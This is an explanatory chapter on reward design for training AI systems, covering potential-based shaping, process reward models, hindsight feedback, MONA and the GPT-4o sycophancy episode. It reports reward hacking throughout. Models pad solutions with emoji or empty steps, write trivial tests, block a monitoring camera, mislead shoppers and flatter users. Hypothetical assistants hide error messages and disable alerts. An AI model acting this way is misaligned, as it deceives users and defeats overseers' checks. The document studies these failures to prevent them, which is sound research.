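The bicycle would have had no reason to circle if riding away from the goal had cost as much as riding towards it earned. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which can be any rough measure of how promising the state is. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the extra reward

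$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less if it is below 1. When it is 1, the extra reward is simply the change in potential. Over a path through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the extra rewards add up to

$$[\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)]+[\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)]+\dots+[\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_{T-1})]=\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of each state in between is added once and subtracted once, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain. On a loop, these are the same state, so the total is zero.

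In a lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) illustrates this with a bicycle on a line of four positions followed by the goal. Each move earns a reward of −1, except the move into the goal, which earns 100. One way to shape the reward is to add 3 for each move towards the goal, except the move into it. The other is to give the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9.

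| | No shaping | 3 for each move towards the goal | Change in potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| One place forward | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| One place back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Forward and back again | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |

With the simple bonus, going forward and back earns 1 each time, so a bicycle that does this for long enough earns more than one that goes straight to the goal. With potentials, the detour lowers the total reward by 2, as it does without shaping. The potentials add the same 9 to every route from the first position to the goal, so the routes rank in the same order as they would without shaping.

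The cancellation also works with discounting. The last term shrinks towards zero on a long path, which leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy from a given state by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward, apart from simple rescaling, can make a worse policy look best in some environment. A designer who uses one therefore needs to know more about the environment to be sure that it doesn't change which policy is best.

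In the three-state model, the designer could give the intermediate state a potential of 2 and the other two a potential of 0. Entering the intermediate state would then earn 2 extra, leaving it would lose 2, and staying there would earn nothing extra. The averages would remain −1 for staying and 0.19 for pursuing the goal. DeepMind (2020) explains the boat in the same terms. The points for targets were a shaping reward that didn't come from a potential, so they changed the best policy from racing to circling.

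However, the rule only preserves the incentives of the designer's original reward. If the support company kept the original "solved" button and added potential-based rewards for diagnosis, false assurance would still earn the most reward in the end. Shaping might delay or hasten that result, but it couldn't prevent it.

Rewarding steps can also go wrong when training cuts an attempt off after a fixed time, because the term $\Phi(s_T)$ then depends on where the agent is. An agent that can't reach the key before the cut-off would do best to wait at the top of the ladder. Designers can avoid this by giving every ending the same potential, which cancels the ladder reward if the agent stops there.

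The designer also has to supply a useful potential. Klassen notes that the ideal choice is the value under the best policy, because the agent could then find the best move by looking only one step ahead. But a designer who already knew that value would have little need to train the agent. A rough estimate, such as the remaining distance to the goal, can still help, and Ng and colleagues report substantial reductions in learning time. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that, for several learning methods, potential-based shaping leads to the same updates as starting the agent with better estimates of what its actions are worth. How much of a head start the agent gets therefore depends on how good the potential is.

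Learned rewards are harder to make safe in this way because their errors may not cancel. Marklund and colleagues describe work by Knox and colleagues on rewards that measure how much worse an action is than the best one available. An exact reward of this kind preserves the best policy. But when Knox and colleagues learned an approximate version from people's preferences, agents trained on it did poorly.

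### Estimating the chance of a right answer

Language models that solve maths problems usually write out their working in steps. A reward for the final answer doesn't show which step went wrong, and it can reinforce bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Developers therefore also use process reward models, which score each step. People can mark the steps for correctness, or an overseer can approve them one by one, but this takes a lot of skilled labour.

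A cheaper method is to have a language model finish a partial solution many times and score it by the fraction of completions that are right. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of five completions, three of which reach the correct answer, so the partial solution scores 0.6. Developers then train the process reward model to predict these scores, so that it can rate new steps without further completions.

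These scores are noisy. If the true chance of success is 0.6, five completions will give a score of 0.4 or less about 32% of the time. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes a variant called "hard estimation", which marks a step as correct if at least one completion succeeds. With eight completions, a mistake that leaves a 20% chance of success would be marked correct about 83% of the time. Using more completions reduces the noise in the first kind of score, but makes hard estimation more likely to mark a bad step as correct.

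The score also depends on the model that completes the remaining steps. A strong model may notice an error and correct it, so the step with the error scores well. A weak model may fail after a good step. The score predicts success, which is only a rough guide to whether the step is correct.

If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the score estimates value, the total reward the model can still expect. Giving the model this score at every step therefore treats value as reward, as in the three-state model. Suppose a model has nearly solved a problem and its partial solution scores 0.9. Twenty more steps that leave the score unchanged would earn it another 18, while the right answer earns 1.

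### Rewarding progress

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) proposes rewarding each step by how much it changes the chance of success. A step that raises the chance from 0.25 to 0.45 receives 0.20, and one that lowers it from 0.65 to 0.60 receives −0.05. Rewarding the chance of success after each step would favour the harmful step, because it started from a better position. Over a whole solution, the changes add up to the final result minus the chance of success at the start, so padding the solution with extra steps adds no reward. This is potential-based shaping with the value, here the chance of success, as the potential.

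Setlur and colleagues show that, because of this cancellation, the progress reward leads to exactly the same update as a reward for the final answer alone if the same model writes the steps and completes them. The progress reward is then safe but adds nothing, so they measure progress with a different model, which they call the prover.

The prover has to be neither too weak nor too strong. Suppose the model being trained has a 10% chance of success after a helpful step and a 2% chance after a mistake. The prover can be the same model given $K$ attempts, counted as successful if any attempt is right. Its chance of success is $1-(1-p)^K$, where $p$ is the chance for one attempt.

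| Attempts ($K$) | Success after a helpful step | Success after a mistake | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 8 points |
| 20 | 88% | 33% | 55 points |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

When the prover gets 20 attempts, the helpful step stands out, but with 1,000 it succeeds whichever step it starts from, so no step seems to matter. Setlur and colleagues also found that a prover weaker than the model in training can be useful, as long as it succeeds more often after good steps than after bad ones.

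During training, a step's progress is added to the usual credit for the final answer. Each step's bonus depends only on its own progress and isn't cancelled by later gains or losses, so the theorem of Ng and colleagues no longer guarantees that the best policy stays the best. The result depends instead on a weaker safeguard, which is that the prover's estimates of progress must correlate with those of the model in training.

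They tested the method on Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Models trained with it were more than 6% more accurate than models trained on a learned score for the whole answer, and needed only a fifth to a sixth as many samples. Earlier step rewards from automatic labels had brought gains of only 1 to 2%.

### What the models learned to do

Without such precautions, training on step scores can go badly wrong. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small Qwen model on maths problems with a reward for the right answer plus a score for every step, which they had built from automatic completions. The model wrote more and more short steps that did nothing to solve the problem, and eventually steps that were just a single word or an emoji. In one solution, such steps scored only between 0.12 and 0.20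 each, but the total reward came to 146.42. The model was less accurate after training than one trained on right answers alone.

Two remedies stabilised training. One uses the difference between adjacent steps' scores as the reward, so most of the rewards cancel out. The other subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a good step that scores 0.98 gets a reward of zero, while an emoji that scores 0.20 gets −0.7.

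*Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar formula, which rewards each step with the logarithm of the probability that the step is correct. A step with a probability of 0.98 lowers the total by 0.02 and one with a probability of 0.2 lowers it by 1.6, so extra steps can never raise the total. The textbook also warns of a problem that neither a cap nor a logarithm would prevent. If the scorer rewards steps for looking plausible, a model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

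Human labels don't remove the problem either. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained their process reward model on steps that people had marked as correct or incorrect. In one training example, the language model wrote three steps of preliminary thinking and then a six-step solution with several errors. The scores for all nine steps added up to 2.54, although the final answer was wrong. The first three steps alone would have earned 2.71. Models trained on such sums learned to think about problems without solving them, and training collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, their average score on five maths benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30.

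Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the score of the worst step, so extra good steps bring no benefit. These are the average benchmark scores, each from the best point in training:

| Model | Before training | Step scores only | Right answers only | Step scores, plus right answers for 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
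| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Runs rewarded with step scores reached the same accuracy as runs rewarded only for right answers, with about 30% as many training steps. Combining the two rewards gave all three models their best average score across the five benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, nearly all of the advantage came from AMC23, where it scored 82.5 with both rewards and 60.0 with either one alone. On the other four benchmarks, its average scores under the three methods were within a point of each other. For the other two models, the combined reward's lead was more even, at roughly 2.5 to 3.5 points on those four benchmarks.

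The table also omits that all the runs trained on step scores alone eventually failed. In one run, at around training step 270, the model began to answer maths problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model scores text from left to right, without access to what comes later, so it gave these openings high scores even though no solution followed. Scoring a solution by its worst step removes the benefit of padding, but an answer with almost no steps can still score well because there is almost nothing in it to mark down.

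An early version of Cheng and colleagues' method also compared answers in a way that put those with many steps at a disadvantage, so the model learned to write its whole solution as one very long step. They fixed this by changing the comparison, but the only fix they found for the empty answers was to use the correct answers to a tenth of the problems.

Later surveys report the same kinds of behaviour. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes models that add many correct but unnecessary steps, or use very few, without getting more answers right. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports meaningless repetition and right answers reached through wrong reasoning. Neither survey shows how common these failures are. The surveys are evidence that several research groups have run into them, and groups are more likely to publish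 a failure they can explain.

Checking some of the final answers doesn't guarantee stable training either. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in a combined run, training collapsed at step 365. A few training steps earlier, the model had begun to produce long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted as correct. The process reward model didn't detect the repetition either, because its training data contained nothing like it. The researchers tried giving these solutions no reward, but the model then learned to repeat itself in ways that their test for repetition couldn't detect.

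## Should the evaluator judge before or after seeing the results?

A support company can ask customers to rate its assistant as the chat ends, or wait a week until they know whether the repair has lasted. An evaluator gives foresight feedback when judging before seeing the consequences, and hindsight feedback when judging afterwards.

The "solved" button collects foresight feedback. The 90% of customers who click it after a false assurance are in effect predicting that the fault will go away, and most of them are wrong. If the company asked again a week later and customers answered accurately, assurance would score 20% and careful repair 70%.

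Judging in hindsight carries a risk despite its apparent advantages. The evaluator can judge only the results they see, and a system trained on that judgement may learn to control what they see. For this reason, researchers at Google DeepMind have argued that very capable systems should learn from evaluators' forecasts instead.

### Supervising the process or the outcome

Stuhlmüller and Byun drew a similar distinction in a 2022 essay for the research organisation Ought. Outcome-based systems learn from their final results. Process-based systems break a task into steps that people can understand and supervise directly. An outcome-based business adviser would learn from the returns on its trades, product launches and hiring decisions, so it would come to favour actions that look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser would imitate actions that a supervisor judged to be good before seeing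 the results, after examining them thoroughly with AI tools.

People often rely on a process when they can't wait for the outcome. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its deployment followed a plan they understood. Stuhlmüller and Byun hope AI systems can help in the same way with policy and long-range forecasting, where results may take decades. They also expect capable systems to eventually game any measure of outcomes, for example by tampering with sensors.

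They conceded that outcome-based training is very attractive, because training a whole system on one metric can almost always improve that metric. In 2022 they thought either approach could still win. Outcome rewards from automatic verifiers have since become the usual choice in maths and programming.

In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, Steven Byrnes questions the distinction between process and outcome. Suppose an AI thinks for a while, prints a proposed step, then thinks again and prints the next one. Each printed step looks like part of a process, but it is also the outcome of the thinking before it, which nobody can see. The AI could have spent that time working out how to mislead the person who reads the step.

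The partial answer in Ought's essay is to keep the hidden computation behind each step small. Byrnes focuses mainly on a version by the AI risk writer Holden Karnofsky, which allows hours of hidden thinking. The AI has no access to the outside world while it thinks. Auditors score some of the proposed steps before anyone carries them out, and each score affects only the thinking that produced that step. The results of a step are never used in training. Byrnes grants that this solves a narrow problem, in which an AI does something slightly harmful, gets better results because of it and so learns to do more of it.

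On this account, the important question is whether an action's real consequences can affect its score. It matters little whether people call what they score a process or an outcome.

### Why ratings on the spot reward exaggeration

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that evaluators should see the consequences before they judge. In one of their examples, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but none of the shop's televisions has it. The shop's chatbot can see the specifications, and the customer can't.

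The paper uses "true utility" to measure how well the customer does. Buying nothing is worth 0 and buying something unsuitable is worth −1. A suitable purchase is worth the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. An honest chatbot leads this customer to buy nothing. Suppose a dishonest chatbot leaves the customer 90% sure that the cheapest television has 8K. The customer then expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 from buying it and will probably rate the chatbot highly, but the purchase is really worth −1.

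Liang and colleagues describe the difference with two values, which in simplified notation are

$$V_{\text{foresight}}=E_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\,[U(s,z)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=E_{s\sim P}\,[U(s,z)]$$

Here $z$ is the customer's state of mind after the conversation, and $s$ is the state of the world, such as the actual resolution of each television. $U(s,z)$ is the utility the customer can expect from acting on $z$ if the world is in state $s$. In the foresight value, $s$ comes from the customer's beliefs $b$, which depend on what the chatbot said, while in the hindsight value, $s$ comes from $P$, a model of the world that has no access to the conversation. With the hindsight value, the chatbot still affects what the customer buys, but it can no longer raise its score by raising the customer's expectations of the purchase.

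The dishonest answer has a foresight value of 0.8 and a hindsight value of −1, while the honest answer has a value of 0 on both. Training therefore favours the dishonest answer if it uses foresight values and the honest answer if it uses hindsight values.

Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences of a chatbot's advice, because waiting for real ones would be slow and letting people suffer from bad advice in order to rate it would be unethical. The chatbot answers, a customer decides what to buy, and a language model acting as the world model describes what happens next, such as that a television arrives and turns out to be 4K. The rater gives a score only after this simulated outcome.

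The simulation must not depend on the chatbot's answer. If the world model's prompt included the claim that the television has 8K, the model might describe the customer happily watching an 8K film, and the chatbot would again be rewarded for lying. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the prompt.

A simulator that makes random mistakes can still be useful. If it got the resolution wrong 20% of the time, the lie would earn 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6 on average, still less than the 0 for honesty. Liang and colleagues argue that the AI has no incentive to distort the simulator's errors, because those errors don't depend on what it tells the customer.

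That is true of the chatbot's words, but its advice also determines which purchases the simulator assesses. Suppose that 80% of new laptops and 50% of refurbished ones last three years, but in the simulator 90% of refurbished ones do. Training would then favour recommending refurbished laptops, even though the simulator never receives the conversation. This error depends on what the chatbot recommends, so the chatbot can learn to exploit it.

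The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that leaving out everything after $N$ steps changes the comparison between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 for no hindsight, about 1.1 for 20 steps and 0.05 for 50. To apply this to ratings, they assume that raters judge what they have seen fairly rationally. The bound offers no protection if someone has hidden the important part.

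### What shoppers thought later

Liang and colleagues tested hindsight simulation on chatbots that advised people about shopping, restaurants and online courses. Instead of using human judgements, they had the model Llama 3.1 70B play the customer, simulate the consequences and choose the more satisfying of two conversations, 10,000 times for each type of advice. In ordinary training, it chose from the conversations alone. In the main form of hindsight training, it first saw whether the product the customer had bought met their requirement.

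Ordinary training raised the ratings and lowered the true utility. A small Llama 2 chatbot ended with an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and a true utility of −0.71. Training with hindsight instead gave it a rating of 0.41 and a utility of 0.18. When Liang and colleagues used the chatbot's own much smaller model to simulate the consequences, utility was still 0.12, so the method didn't depend on a very good simulator in this task.

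They then recruited 200 people online and gave each of them one of ten shopping scenarios with a requirement to meet. Half used a Llama 3 chatbot with ordinary training, and half used one trained with hindsight. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and participants rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

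| | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating on the spot (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

With about 100 people in each group, chance could easily produce the 0.05 difference between the first ratings, but the later differences are too large for chance to explain. A shop that surveyed customers only at the checkout could not have told which chatbot was misleading them.

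However, this task suited hindsight unusually well. Each participant had a stated requirement and could tell from a single fact whether the product met it. Career advice, by contrast, may take years to prove good or bad, and the result will also depend on many other things. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for long, multi-stage processes.

The simulated raters are another weak point. In a separate check, 30 people compared the same two shops in each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the simulated rater every time. That is encouraging, but ten scenarios is a small sample. A simulated rater that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of matching it in all ten.

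The effects also extended to other tasks. On HaluEval, which tests whether models can recognise made-up answers, ordinary training on shopping conversations lowered a Llama 3 model's question-answering accuracy from 57% to 50%. After hindsight training, it was 58%.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives some theoretical support for changing what raters see. The paper analyses an idealised form of RLHF, with unlimited data and exact optimisation, and traces sycophancy (a system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear) to raters' preferences rather than to a failure to learn them. If that is right, a more accurate reward model would reproduce the raters' preference for agreement more closely. Showing raters the results could help because it changes their ratings. The paper suggests other remedies, such as feedback based on explicit rules, or a direct penalty for agreement if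 designers can detect it reliably.

### Consequences that the rater never sees

Hindsight doesn't help with facts that the results never reveal. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but a chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that only the $950 model did. The customer bought it, and the racks were adjustable. The purchase had a utility of 770 / 950 = 0.81, while the cheaper model would have had a utility of 1, but the customer had no way to find that out.

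During training, the rater saw only how the product the simulated customer bought turned out. Liang and colleagues also trained chatbots with hindsight that revealed the facts about every option, and this brought ratings and utility closer together. Real customers seldom learn that much about products they didn't buy.

Lang and colleagues (2024) studied evaluators who see only part of what happened. According to Liang and colleagues, that work shows how RLHF can reward a system for withholding information that would have lowered its score. In such a case, the evaluator is wrong about the interaction that just took place, not about what will happen later.

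Suppose the support assistant can hide the error message that a failed repair produces, and 60% of customers with an unfixed fault then click "solved" instead of 10%. The expected reward for careful repair rises from 0.59 to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.74, although the assistant fixes no more faults.

Asking customers for a rating a week later would correct this if they had noticed the fault by then. But the assistant might also switch off the alerts that tell customers when their connection drops. Some customers would then never notice the fault and would still give a good rating after a week.

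### Learning from forecasts, one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses strategies like this one. It defines multi-step reward hacking as an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward and includes at least two steps that were each necessary but not sufficient. Switching off the alerts brings no immediate reward, but it raises a later rating.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training credits an action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ with its own reward and the rewards that follow:

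$$r(s_i,a_i)+E\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and it replaces this with

$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The optimisation is short-sighted, so any long-term planning it rewards has to come from the overseer's forecast. The approval must not use what happened after the action, which rules out step scores calculated from the success rate of completed attempts.

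MONA rewards steps by how promising they look, but it doesn't add up the approvals, so it avoids the mistake that left an Atari agent at the top of a ladder. In the three-state model, suppose the overseer scores each move by how much more the new state is worth than the common state. An agent in the intermediate state gets 18.6 for staying and 19.8 for moving to the goal, so it moves. Ordinary training would add up the 18.6 from every step, so the agent would stay in the intermediate state.

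Farquhar and colleagues express the safety argument as a theorem about incentives, using a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state to every later reward. Under MONA, later rewards don't count towards the current action, so the agent has no incentive to control later states. It still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for instance by making a bad action sound useful.

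The theorem also doesn't prove that MONA agents will never carry out a multi-step hack. An agent might take the first step for some other reason and then find that the second step earns reward. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than training that searches for such plans.

MONA can produce better policies than imitation. If the overseer scores each action by how well an expert would do after it, then at each step the agent picks the action after which the expert would do best. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this agent does at least as well overall as the expert. If the overseer instead forecasts perfectly how well the best possible policy would do after each action, the agent's own policy is also the best possible.

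### Easy tests and a blocked camera

In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to solve it. Another copy of the model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The program's main reward was the share of these tests it passed. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They think this instruction may have affected what the model explored.

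In ordinary training, the reward for the program also shaped how the model wrote its tests. After about 500 training steps, it had learned to write trivial tests. For a problem about sorting lists, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order. Its program then returned the list unchanged and passed every test.

MONA used the same scores, but only the score for the tests affected how the model learned to write them. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward than the one trained ordinarily, but its programs did much better on separate, high-quality tests. Writing narrow tests no longer brought the model extra reward, even though the overseer was no better at spotting them. In another experiment, on loan decisions, ordinary training produced a model that relied on applicants' nationality despite a monitor meant to prevent this, while MONA did not.

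The programming experiment still allowed a single-step hack. The model could write a program that recognised the ten test inputs and returned the expected answers without solving the problem. MONA would not discourage this, because the reward would come in the same step.

The camera experiment used a small grid with an agent, two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 at each step. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, so a camera monitored the hole and ended the episode when it detected a box there. But the agent could block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole. Episodes lasted at most 50 steps, so the penalties totaled at most 0.5, which was always less than the reward for a second box.

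To simulate an overseer, Farquhar and colleagues calculated how well a policy with the intended behaviour would do from each position. They added random noise to these forecasts and varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. With accurate forecasts, an agent that optimised one step at a time pushed in one box and stopped. Agents that optimised further ahead blocked the camera more often.

With noisy forecasts, agents needed to look further ahead to complete the task reliably. Even with a lot of noise, there was a range of planning horizons at which they did the task well without blocking the camera, but a designer would have to know that range. Very noisy approval led to more hacking than no approval at all.

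A version with neural networks showed the same difference between MONA and ordinary training. MONA also removed the trick when training began with a policy that always blocked the camera, so its success wasn't only due to the policy never discovering the trick.

The simulated overseer had a large advantage over a real one because its forecasts came from a policy that already behaved as intended, and the noise did not systematically favour blocking the camera. A human overseer might consistently approve the wrong kind of plan, for example because it sounded clever, and adding random noise doesn't test for that kind of error.

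### When approval depends on results

Letting the overseer try out each action and see what follows might improve its forecasts, but it can also bring back multi-step hacking. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by having a frozen model finish the task after the agent's first step and using the result as the approval. The agent quickly learned to take first steps that made the frozen model complete the hack, even though the training was still short-sighted.

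They present this as a concrete problem for the kind of hindsight feedback Liang and colleagues propose. The comparison is fair in one respect, since the frozen model acted on what the agent had written, much as a simulated customer acts on a chatbot's advice. In both cases, training rewards whatever leads the other party to a high-scoring result.

But the two projects used very different measures of the result. Farquhar and colleagues deliberately built a task in which the measured outcome rewarded something the designers didn't want. In the shopping study, the hindsight feedback was based on whether the product met the requirement, which was close to what the designers wanted. Basing approval on results is much more dangerous if a system can get good results in ways nobody intended.

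Farquhar and colleagues order methods of giving approval by how much they depend on results. In the safest method, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves after the agent's action. This restricts approval to plans that the overseer could carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect that in many cases the overseer should instead predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues.

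Further along, the overseer could ask a prediction market, where traders bet on the result. This might produce better forecasts, but traders who spotted a hidden hack would bet on it earning a high reward. The overseer would then approve the action without learning why the traders liked it. Next, the overseer could use simulated results. At the far end, the overseer runs the whole task in the real world and uses the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

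*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) used the published code to reproduce the difference between MONA and ordinary training with neural networks. It also introduced several ways of learning the approval, to begin testing how much the approval can depend on results without undermining MONA. The reproduction makes the original result more credible, but it used the same small grid.

The choice of evaluator can matter, as a hypothetical example with the support assistant shows. Suppose an engineer reads each proposed action before it is taken and forecasts the chance of a lasting repair. Suppose also that if the assistant has switched off customers' alerts, 60% of those with an unfixed fault won't notice it within a week.

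| Behaviour | Faults fixed | Customers satisfied on the spot | Customers satisfied a week later | Engineer's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful repair | 70% | 59% | 70% | 65% |
| False assurance | 20% | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| Careful repair with alerts switched off | 70% | 59% | 88% | 60% |
| Unfamiliar new repair | 85% | 50% | 85% | 40% |

Training on the customers' first impressions would lead to false assurance. Training on their later ratings would lead to careful repair with the alerts switched off. Training on the engineer's forecasts would lead to ordinary careful repair. This is honest but 15 percentage points worse than the new repair, which the engineer doesn't yet understand.

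The engineer does well here because false assurance doesn't fool them. Customers who give feedback on the spot are also using foresight, but they do much worse. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA can't prevent sycophancy, since a flattering answer needs only one step. They propose addressing it with better oversight, such as tools that help people evaluate an AI's work, and consider this safer than hindsight for future superhuman systems.

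### What each method gives up

MONA's main drawback is that it can miss good strategies that no overseer would foresee. In a 2016 match, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that top players at first took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who scored moves in advance would probably have marked it down, so Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have been very unlikely to learn it.

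In Go, the rules determine who has won, so a strange move that wins is a good move. In most real tasks, a strange action that scores well may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the score. MONA tends to give up both kinds of action. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could usually still detect and patch reward hacking. They expect that approach to stop working as systems become more capable.

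Byrnes thinks far more would be lost than a few moments of brilliance. Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to ask a bolt supplier about the temperature at which it tempers its steel. An auditor who hasn't followed the whole project can't tell whether the question matters. Because the AI's reward depends only on the audit, the auditor must be able to pick out the one useful proposal from perhaps a million that look much like it, rather than just approve a good proposal on reflection.

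Byrnes sees a similar problem with requests for information. An AI might ask to buy a $225 document on laser safety because it is unsure about a rule. The auditor can't see whether the AI really is unsure, and can reward only requests that look useful. He suspects that a very capable AI trained this way might be unable to achieve anything significant.

This may be too pessimistic. An auditor can ask for reasons, use other AI systems to check them, and spend days on an important decision. Farquhar and colleagues allow the overseer to use whole research projects to decide on approval. But explanations give an AI more opportunity to persuade the overseer, and a thorough audit of every step could take more effort than the work itself. Byrnes says his view depends on how he expects future AI to learn and may not apply to systems based on language models. He also thinks that judging in advance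 might not disadvantage the systems of the time, and might even help them.

Judging after seeing the results means the system can learn from surprises. If the new repair works, customers will be satisfied a week later whether or not an engineer expected it to work. But designers have to wait for the consequences or trust a simulator, and they have to accept noise from luck and outcome bias. Much of that noise averages out over many conversations, and a simulator can show several possible results of the same advice.

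Designers can combine judging before and after the results. Stuhlmüller and Byun describe a business adviser that uses predicted long-term results only to choose between actions that look similarly good in foresight. With the support assistant, this would exclude false assurance. But the engineer's forecasts for careful repair with and without the alerts differ by only five points. If the company treated those two options as similarly good, the assistant would choose between them based on customers' later ratings and switch off the alerts.

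## What happened when user approval and passed tests were the reward?

ChatGPT users can rate each reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which works much like the support company's "solved" button. In April 2025, OpenAI used these ratings as an extra reward in an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered people.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

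OpenAI wanted a model that would help people explore ideas and make decisions. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday its staff could see something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

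OpenAI gave two explanations that week. First, its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explained that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second explanation was more detailed and more cautious. OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a reward based on the thumbs data, and also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of a user's earlier conversations.

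OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believed the changes had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the thumbs data had probably made the shift larger. OpenAI did not claim that the thumbs reward alone caused the problem, and neither account includes an experiment that separates its effect from those of the other changes.

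Changes that are harmless separately can do harm together, as an invented example shows. Someone asks about a poor business plan. On the main reward, an honest reply scores 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5. The honest reply gets a thumbs-up 50% of the time and the flattering one 90%. If the thumbs make up 40% of the total reward, the honest reply earns 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68 and the flattering one earns 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66, so training still favours honesty. Suppose memory then lets the model tailor its flattery so well that it gets a thumbs-up every time. The flattering reply now earns 0.70, and training favours it. Without the thumbs reward, the better memory would have made no difference, because the honest reply would still score higher on the main reward.

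Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, users' preferences between answers, and how much they use the model. A flattering model could do well on all three, so the trial had much the same weakness as the new reward.

None of OpenAI's tests before one release measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded well. OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision.

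OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let bad behaviour block a release even when user trials look good, and to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Long-term satisfaction is a form of hindsight feedback, so giving it more weight should help when bad advice has visible results. It may help less when a chatbot has encouraged someone's grudge, because that person could be just as pleased with the chatbot a month later.

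Models can still be sycophantic. Simon Willison, a programmer, quotes figures that Anthropic published in 2026 on conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Events seldom prove advice on either subject wrong. The figures don't show how much of the sycophancy came from rewarding approval.

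### Training on the choices of simulated audiences

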